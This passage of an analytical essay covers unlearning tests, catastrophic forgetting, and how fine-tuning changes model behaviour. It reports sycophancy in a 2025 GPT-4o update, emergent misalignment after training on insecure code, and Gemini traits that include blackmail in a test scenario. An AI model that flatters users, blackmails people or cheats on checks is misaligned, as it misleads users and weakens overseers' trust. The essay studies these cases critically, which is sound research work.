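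The test doesn't support so firm a statement. It trains the model on the same sentence it measures, as in the first row of the birthday table, and it has no control model trained on the same kind of text without the secret. Such a model might also learn one short sentence within a few steps. The step counts are also hard to interpret. The unedited model is listed at two steps, so one edited model "recovered" the secret faster than a model that had never lost it.

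The probe's perfect accuracy is no more informative, because with only one secret and one control sentence, a classifier can tell the two apart by their wording, as Rupa and Andy acknowledge.

A gentler version of the test did include a rough equivalent of a never-taught model, a randomly initialised network. Rupa and Andy trained both it and the edited model for 50 steps on background text from the same domain, without the secret. The edited model's probability of completing the secret stayed below 0.3%, and the random network's stayed below 1.6%. By this test, the edited model was no closer to the secret than the random network. But the background text didn't train the model to produce the secret, so the test could have missed a secret that was suppressed well enough.

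The better evidence comes from models that had memorised nine secrets. The probe is trained on eight of them and tested on the ninth, so it can't rely on the wording of one sentence. The test also has a proper control, a network of the same design trained on the same opening words but with a new random continuation each time, which left it nothing to memorise. The probe's best accuracy was 66% on the control and 100% on the model with the secrets. It was still 100% after an edit that cut the model's recall of the secrets from 98% to less than 0.01%.

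Some trace of the memorisation therefore survived the edit, though it is less clear what. The probe only distinguishes memorised openings from other openings and doesn't recover the secrets. A model could lose a text but keep a sign that it has seen the text before.

Probing tests, like relearning tests, need a comparison with a model that was never taught the material. Rupa and Andy measured how much better a probe separates memorised passages from paraphrases than it separates two sets of paraphrases from each other. The difference averaged 32 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 19 in an untrained copy with random weights. More than half of the apparent memory therefore came from the architecture, although the random network showed no difference in the deepest layer.

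They also found that a probe trained on passages Pythia had memorised in pretraining did no better than chance on a passage they had added by fine-tuning. That agrees with Deeb and Roger's warning that facts planted for an experiment may be stored differently from facts a model picked up in pretraining, and that results about removing one kind may not carry over to the other.

### Slow return and broken models

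An ability's slow return during retraining can also mislead. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, targeting questions about hazardous biology and computer security. They gave 11 of the resulting models the same small amount of retraining.

They also measured how much each method had changed the inside of the model. For every weight they took the squared gradient of the loss on the forgotten material, averaged over the texts, which gives a list *F* of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. The size of the change is

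‖*F*_before − *F*_after‖ / ‖*F*_before‖.

They computed the same figure for ordinary text, to see whether the damage had spread.

| Group | Change on forgotten material | Change on ordinary text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly changed (3 methods) | under 0.1% | small | about 0 points |
| Changed, still working (5 methods) | 6% to 8% | small | 6 to 30 points |
| Badly damaged (3 methods) | 3% to 14% | 11% to 15% | 0 to 1 point |

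Among the 11 models, those with larger internal changes on the forgotten material tended to recover more. The rank correlation was 0.65 (1 would mean the two rankings match exactly). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 3% of the time.

This correlation may be surprising, since one might expect a deeper change to be harder to undo. But part of it is close to automatic. The three methods in the first group had barely lowered the model's accuracy, so there was little to regain. How much a working model regained must also depend on how much it had lost, and DPO had reduced accuracy on the target questions by only 9%. With only five models left, the correlation can't show much about what makes knowledge recoverable.

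The models in the last group had dropped to the guessing level on the target questions and stayed there, but they had also lost much of their general ability. A model that can no longer handle ordinary questions will fail biology questions whether or not the biology is still in its weights, so these results do not show that the knowledge was erased. Tests for slow return therefore also need to measure general ability.

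Peleg and colleagues looked for another internal sign of recoverable knowledge. They take a question that names a subject and the same question with the name removed, and subtract one set of activations from the other. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. Across about 45 unlearned models, those with more scatter tended to recover less knowledge from examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51). For other recovery methods, different measures were useful, and the direction of the relationship could change. There may be no single internal score for how erased a fact is, because the score would depend on how someone tries to recover the fact.

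### When unlearned models learn more slowly than new ones

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) included a control that language-model papers usually lack, a new model trained only on the data that was not to be forgotten. They could do this because they worked with small image generators. One, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, had to forget the digit 1. Another, trained on CelebA's faces, had to forget male faces. For each task, they trained the original and new generators on 20 of the forgotten images for 50 steps, then divided each model's gain by the corresponding new generator's gain.

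For faces, the ratio was between 1.33 and 1.53 with every unlearning method. The unlearned generators went back to producing male faces more readily than a generator that had never seen any, so they had kept some of what they had learned about them. For digits, the ratio was between 0.26 and 0.32 with every method except gradient ascent, where it was zero. That zero means little, because gradient ascent had completely ruined the generator's images.

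Mandal and Gottwald take the result for digits as a sign that the generator had forgotten the digit 1. But a generator that had only forgotten the digit should relearn it about as fast as a new one learns it, with a ratio near 1. The ratio was 0.3, so something was slowing its relearning. Unlearning may have left the weights in a state that makes the digit hard to relearn. Such resistance may be even better than forgetting for someone who only wants the digit never to appear again, but it doesn't show that the weights no longer contain the knowledge.

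Each ratio comes from one run and 128 generated images, so the exact values could easily change, but the gap between digits and faces is too large and too consistent across methods to be only noise. Although neither generator is a language model, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that unlearned material always comes back quickly.

In *SoK*, a survey of methods for keeping data out of models, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that forgetting should be judged by how easily a model relearns. They ran a small test with image classifiers, comparing unlearned classifiers with one retrained without the forgotten class. Most of the unlearned classifiers behaved clearly differently from the retrained one during recovery, but the one that had undergone plain fine-tuning did not.

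### Where real absence comes from

The most reliable way to keep a model from having some knowledge is never to teach it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of later training on such text, or 300 million tokens, and outperformed existing post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. They showed no loss in their other abilities. A model whose knowledge has been erased should behave the same way when tested.

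O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when somebody put it in the prompt. Filtering works best for knowledge found in recognisable documents. It could not remove logical reasoning, which a model can learn from almost any text.

Distillation is a second way to erase an ability, and it helps show why ordinary unlearning falls short. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an ideal case, training a model that had been trained on the unwanted material to imitate one that had never seen it. The first model's behaviour came to match the second's, but a few steps of fine-tuning brought the unwanted ability back. When they instead trained a network with random weights to imitate an unlearned model, the new network copied the behaviour without acquiring the hidden ability.

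Rupa and Andy found a matching result in the ideal case. They took their model that contained nine secrets and trained it to imitate the network that contained none. Its recall of the secrets fell from 98% to about 0.003%, and its general predictions were as good as its teacher's. The probe still recognised held-out secrets in it with 92% accuracy, compared with at most 66% in the teacher.

The difference comes from the starting weights. Training changes weights only while the model's outputs are wrong according to the loss. Once a model that has the secret information gives the same outputs as one that never learned it, the loss no longer drives training to remove what remains in its weights. A network with random weights starts without that information and can learn little of it from its teacher's outputs.

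Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried a compromise, adding noise to an unlearned model's weights and then repairing the damage by distillation. More noise takes more computing time and leaves less of the unlearned knowledge to recover. At the strongest setting, on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the result was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. Noise destroys stored knowledge whether or not that knowledge affects the outputs, which the usual unlearning loss can't do.

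The evidence so far comes from deliberate attempts to remove knowledge. Since these often leave the knowledge in place, fine-tuning for some other purpose would probably delete even less. That inference needs checking, though, because unlearning methods stop once the answer disappears, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can run for a long time and doesn't target any particular knowledge.

### Abilities lost by accident

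Models often get worse at old tasks while they learn new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, a term that implies the old ability is gone, though the model may still have it.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) proposed a different explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. A model must infer its task from the prompt, and fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions may therefore treat a list of worked examples as an instruction, and fail to continue the pattern as its base model would. If the skill is intact, it should return when the prompt looks less like the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data in their experiments was mostly in English, so translating prompts into another language made them less like it, and this restored part of the lost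 ability to learn from examples.

This test doesn't change the model's weights, so any ability the prompt brings back was still in the model. Relearning is less conclusive because the retraining may have taught the skill from scratch. In this test, though, the prompt reversed only some of the loss. The rest may have been real damage, or the translation may have made the task harder.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. In experiments with artificial data, where they controlled every fact, they found that the first steps of training on a new task could reduce performance on an old one. They argue that these early drops often come from a loss of "task alignment", meaning how well the model applies its knowledge to the task, while the knowledge itself remains. Freezing the lowest layers during training reduced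 the loss in performance considerably. The timing supports their explanation, because a few small updates are unlikely to overwrite many separate facts.

In 2026 work on evolution strategies, which train a model by trying random changes to its weights and keeping what helps, a score fell by 8 points and then recovered as the same training continued. Anyone who tested the model only at the low point would have concluded that it had forgotten the ability. The recovery suggests that the ability was temporarily suppressed, unless the later training taught it again.

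Some losses are more severe. The damaged models in Ataee and Triantafillou's experiment lost general abilities that nobody had meant to remove, and brief retraining on the subjects targeted for unlearning raised accuracy on those subjects by at most about one point. However, the unlearning methods were far harsher than normal fine-tuning, and the test didn't try to restore the general abilities. In Jain and colleagues' toy models, one counting skill came back only somewhat faster than a control model learned it, so the skill had been partly erased.

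Abilities lost by accident in ordinary fine-tuning probably range from suppressed to erased. The evidence so far leans towards suppression, but it comes largely from cases in which researchers tried to recover an ability and succeeded.

### How to read the results

The table lists the main observations from such tests, with the conclusion that each one supports and the mistake it most easily leads to.

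| Observation | What it supports | The error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Fast return on items left out of the retraining | Suppression, if a never-taught model gains much less from the same retraining | Mistaking an easy rule, a lucky guess or a newly learned answer format for stored knowledge |
| Slow return | Erasure, if the model learns about as fast as a never-taught one and still works normally | Mistaking a broken model, or one that resists learning, for one that has forgotten |
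| Readable by a probe | A surviving trace, if the probe does clearly worse on a never-taught model | Assuming that the model can use the trace, or that a score far below chance means there is none |
| Restored by a different prompt | Rerouting, since the weights are the same before and after | Counting information supplied in the prompt as the model's own, or taking a few failed prompts as proof of erasure |

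## When redirected access defines a product's behaviour

People who use a chatbot care about how it responds and rarely about which abilities remain in its weights. Two products can share a base model and nearly all its stored knowledge, yet one flatters its users while the other corrects them. If their behaviour differs enough, a safety test or a good review of one product is little evidence about the other.

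### Five measurements

How large is large enough depends on what the product is for, but five questions help to decide.

1. **How much do first answers change?** Testers put the same questions to both products and compare the answers. They also need to ask each product twice. If the two products disagree on 30% of yes-or-no questions, but each disagrees with itself on 25%, fine-tuning explains little of the difference.
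2. **How broad is the change?** The questions should include subjects that the fine-tuning data never touched.
3. **How stable is it across prompts?** A difference that vanishes when the user rephrases the question or switches language matters less than one that persists.
4. **Could a prompt do the same to the original?** If so, customers could have had the new behaviour without any training.
5. **Who can reverse it?** Sometimes a user can do it with an instruction. Sometimes it takes access to the weights, or to the training data.

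The first question is about first answers because users can seldom pick the best of a thousand. A gain in reliability alone can therefore make a different product. None of the five questions measures how serious a change's effects are. A change that affects one reply in ten thousand would score close to zero on the first question, even if that reply told someone to stop taking their medicine.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

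OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

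OpenAI's reinforcement learning adds up several reward signals, and the update introduced one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer gets 1.0 from the main signal and 0.3 from user ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.4 and 0.8. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for the rest, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.48. If the main signal counts for only 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.64 to 0.58, and training makes flattery more likely. The model needs no new knowledge, because it could write both answers from the start.

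The change was broad and appeared in ordinary use. A new system prompt removed much of it, which suggests that the more balanced behaviour was still available, as we would expect from rerouting. But OpenAI evidently didn't consider the prompt sufficient, since it replaced the model anyway. Users could write their own instructions, but only OpenAI could restore the old weights. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that a single default personality couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

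Rerouting may not fully explain the change, because the update also included fresher data. Neither account gives sycophancy scores for the two versions, so the size of the change is unknown.

The episode also exposes a weakness in the first question, because a comparison of first answers finds only the differences that somebody has thought to score. OpenAI compared the two versions before the launch. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead.

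### Insecure code and bad advice

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can also change behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Some of the resulting models praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

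Later studies differ on how reliably this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the coding task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping earlier. When they fine-tuned on medical data instead, stopping early prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

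*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even when the fine-tuning trains only a rank-1 adapter. The training data may explain part of the disagreement, because several later experiments used bad advice in plain language, which is closer to the test questions than code is. The paper also objects to reporting a single rate of misbehaviour, since two models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways. Its benchmark is close to what the question about breadth requires, because it measures the shift in eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

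Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning on one subject changes a model's behaviour on others. One explanation is that the model infers from the training data what kind of author to imitate. Someone who writes careless code would presumably also give careless medical advice. Another is that the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour.

Nadaf tested the first explanation on Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same response twice, once after text describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after text describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. He collected these differences in four subject areas, including code and sport, and found that they occupied much the same small set of directions.

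He then removed those directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. When he added the first set of directions to the original model, without fine-tuning it, the model gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The second result is the stronger evidence for rerouting, because it brings out the conduct without changing any weights. The first is harder to interpret because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have blocked all of the harmful learning and not just its spread. Nadaf's directions also come from an instruction-tuned model, and that tuning could have created them. In his runs on Betley and colleagues' code, the expected contrast was missing. The insecure versions gave misaligned answers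 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%.

The disposition was also hard to reverse. Nadaf tried three ways of editing it out of the finished weights, and none worked. Only interventions during training worked, and they somewhat reduced the model's abilities.

### Traits that survive filtering

Developers who want to prevent an unwanted trait need to know which stage of post-training introduces it. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with SFT alone, using Gemini's own SFT data. They compared the results with the released models, which had also gone through the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

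One test measured how often the model made the wrong choice in dilemmas. Others counted unsafe replies to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. In another, the model had to speed up a program and could cheat on the script that timed it. The team also ran 50,000 anonymised user prompts through the models and used automatic raters to look for unwanted behaviour. The SFT-only models and the released ones were "remarkably similar" on all of these.

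This is good evidence that the later stages changed little on these tests. It doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, because the comparison leaves out the pretrained models without SFT. Google DeepMind credits the combination of the two, which is a weaker claim than the title makes. One reader of the post suggested another explanation, that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be ineffective. The team doesn't extend the result to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

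When SFT introduces an unwanted trait, deleting the training examples that display it often works surprisingly poorly as a remedy, Google DeepMind reports in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a follow-up from June 2026. The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT: it refused to believe that the year was 2026, expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

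The team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 data, changing only which model wrote the answers. The blackmail and the doubts about the date appeared with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on which model wrote the answers.

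The next experiment treated a small set of prompts separately. For doubts about the date, the set was the 734 prompts where one of the answers mentioned a date, and for blackmail, it was the 540 where one of the answers involved role-play.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all the others | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
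| None, because the team deleted the prompts | Gemini's | Still present |

Replacing the examples gives the model different ones to follow, whereas deleting them leaves it with no instruction for such cases, so it may fall back on what the other answers suggest. Google DeepMind considers two versions of this idea. The remaining data may contain mild forms of the trait that the filter misses, or the model may infer from the data as a whole what sort of assistant it is supposed to be. The experiments do not distinguish between the two.

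The results are preliminary, and the team chose the sets of prompts by guesswork. Blackmail also depended much less on one set than the table suggests. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts about harmful requests, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

For the fifth question, this means that even the company with all the training data may be unable to remove a trait by deleting examples. A shared base model also may not fully explain why products resemble each other. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash had the same pretrained weights, and the two traits depended on which model wrote the answers. A product could therefore pick up habits from a competitor's model without using that model's weights.

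### Predicting what people would choose

Social scientists increasingly use language models as stand-ins for human participants. A helpful assistant may be worse for this than its base model. Binz, Akata and colleagues tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), using Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word.

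Given each transcript, the models assigned a probability to every response the participant gave. The measure is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so lower is better. Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model scored better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison.

The differences are small. Binz and colleagues express them as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is commonly considered a small effect. The average was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. But the gap has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It also varies by subject, from 0.06 for economic games to 0.18 for experiments on language, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*.

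Overconfidence can't fully explain the post-trained models' higher loss, because Binz and colleagues found that they were also less accurate on experiments with a fixed set of options. Overconfidence alone raises loss without changing accuracy. Suppose 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67, and a model that gives it 99% has a loss of 1.85, but both predict A and are right 60% of the time. Since the post-trained models were less accurate, the option they rated most likely must have changed in some cases.

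Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human heuristics and biases the base model had learned. This claim goes beyond the evidence. An assistant that has learned to solve a logic puzzle correctly may still retain information about the mistake most people make, without using it to predict the next response. The experiment measures only the predictions, which would be worse whether that information was lost or just unused.

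The additional tests don't settle whether the assistants kept their base models' ability to predict human choices. Adding the standard chat template made the assistants' predictions worse. Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details had almost no effect (between −0.02 and 0.02), but it didn't help the base models either, so it was a poor way to recover any lost ability. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of such transcripts, did clearly better on new tasks (0.28). This shows that fine-tuning can improve these predictions, but not that an assistant has kept its base model's ability. A relearning test could settle the question if it held out very different experiments for testing and included a comparison model that had never learned to predict human choices well.

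The distinction hardly matters to a researcher who wants simulated participants today. The gap appeared on first predictions, in every subject area, with and without the chat template, and no prompt tried so far has closed it. The researcher can avoid it by using the base model, if its developer has published the weights.

### R1 1776 and Composer 2

Some companies build products by fine-tuning a model that another company trained. In 2025, the AI search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1, which avoided questions that are censored in China or answered them with official positions. Perplexity named the result R1 1776 and stated on the model card that it was a post-trained version of DeepSeek-R1.

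The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* reports that Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored subjects and built a system to detect them, which collected 40,000 prompts in several languages. The company then fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 on such prompts with factual answers to produce R1 1776. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original model repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis, which eWeek reports included possible Chinese retaliation through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

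Perplexity measured the change with a test of more than 1,000 examples, according to its *R1 1776* model card. Human raters and language models judged how likely a model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply. Counting sanitised replies is important because a model can censor its answers without refusing, as the newer Qwen models that Frank tested did. Perplexity also checked the model's maths and reasoning.

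R1 1776 is a different product from DeepSeek-R1 for anyone who asks about these subjects, though its other answers are probably much the same. It's less clear how far the fine-tuning only redirected access to what the model had already learned. DeepSeek-R1 must already have learned about tariffs and export bans, but Perplexity's training answers also supplied facts, some of which it may not have learned before. Anyone can undo the change by downloading the original weights.

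Cursor, which makes a programming tool, was less forthcoming about its coding model Composer 2. In March 2026, users spotted references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement part of an authorised commercial partnership.

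Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, defended the company by saying that Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total compute and Cursor's own training for the other three-quarters. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two steps in that training, further pretraining and then reinforcement learning on programming tasks that closely resemble what customers do.

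The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, the company's internal test, and its predecessor scored 44.2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking 63.9. These figures help customers choose between products, but they don't measure what Cursor added. Measuring that requires comparing Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 on the same tasks, using the same tools and the best available prompt.

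### A third of the original compute

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for the result. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 on general-purpose AI models use training compute as an indicator of when this happens. A company counts as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of a fixed threshold. Its duties as a provider are largely limited to the modification. For example, it must document the new training data.

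Compute appeals to regulators because a company can calculate it before release, and nobody has to agree on what to test. The guidelines use it as a sign that a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, but it is a poor sign of whether the model's behaviour has changed.

| Fine-tuning | What changed for users | Compute relative to the original | Above a third? |
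|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Harmful replies on unrelated subjects, in some models | About 0.00005% | No |
| R1 1776 | Direct answers on censored subjects | Under 0.02% | No |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 | Long reasoning before each answer | About 5% | No |
| Composer 2 | Better results on Cursor's own programming test | About 300% | Yes |

The first two percentages are rough estimates. The one for code assumes 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's main pretraining mix. The one for R1 1776 assumes 40,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each and at least a trillion tokens of pretraining. Even if both estimates are wrong by a factor of a hundred, these modifications are still far below a third. The 200 ordinary assistant examples that were enough to make a Llama base model follow misleading cues in chat format would also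 be far below it.

The figure for Composer 2 follows from Robinson's statement, since three-quarters of the total is three times the remaining quarter. It is uncertain because The Decoder reports that he was referring to a quarter of the *pretraining*. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi checkpoint, and 85% of its compute was Cursor's own, according to handyai (2026) in *Model Drop*. That would be almost six times the compute used for the checkpoint.

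A company could also cross the threshold with a change that users hardly notice, for example by using half the original compute to train the model on more text of the same kind. And because the threshold is relative to the original compute, a company that starts from a larger model can do more training before it counts as a provider.

The AI Act applies a different test to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company can become the provider of such a system by putting its name on it, by modifying it substantially, or by giving an existing system a new, high-risk purpose. Someone who turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool using only a prompt can therefore take on a provider's duties. This test is based on a product's purpose, which is closer to what its users experience. It still wouldn't cover a change like the GPT-4o update, in which the maker, the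 name and the purpose all stayed the same.

### The case for assessing the base model

One could object that this attention to products is misplaced because nobody can thoroughly test every version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, and thousands of companies may fine-tune a popular open model. A careful assessment of the base model would cover the knowledge and many of the flaws that all these versions share. It would also be less likely to miss dangerous knowledge that fine-tuning can hide and a little more training brings back.

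There is some evidence that even the effects of later fine-tuning depend on what was already in the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on test questions, recorded before any harmful fine-tuning, to predict which questions would get more or less misaligned answers afterwards. This worked with both the pretrained model and the instruction-tuned one. Nadaf's directions also existed before the harmful training that used them.

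The objection is convincing for the risks posed by models whose weights anyone can download. The worst such a model can do depends on what its weights contain, and one version's refusals are weak evidence of that. A regulator worried about instructions for biological weapons should examine the base model and test how quickly its knowledge returns after safety training.

It is much less convincing for everyday conduct. A base model can continue a text in the voice of a careful doctor, a flatterer or a propagandist, so an assessment of the base model can only list what its products might do. What a product does by default depends on its post-training, and small differences in post-training can matter a great deal. Even Zhang and colleagues' method predicts the effects of a particular fine-tune, so an assessor would have to know about that fine-tune in advance. In April 2025, ChatGPT's users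 had no access to GPT-4o's weights and could use only the version OpenAI was running that day.
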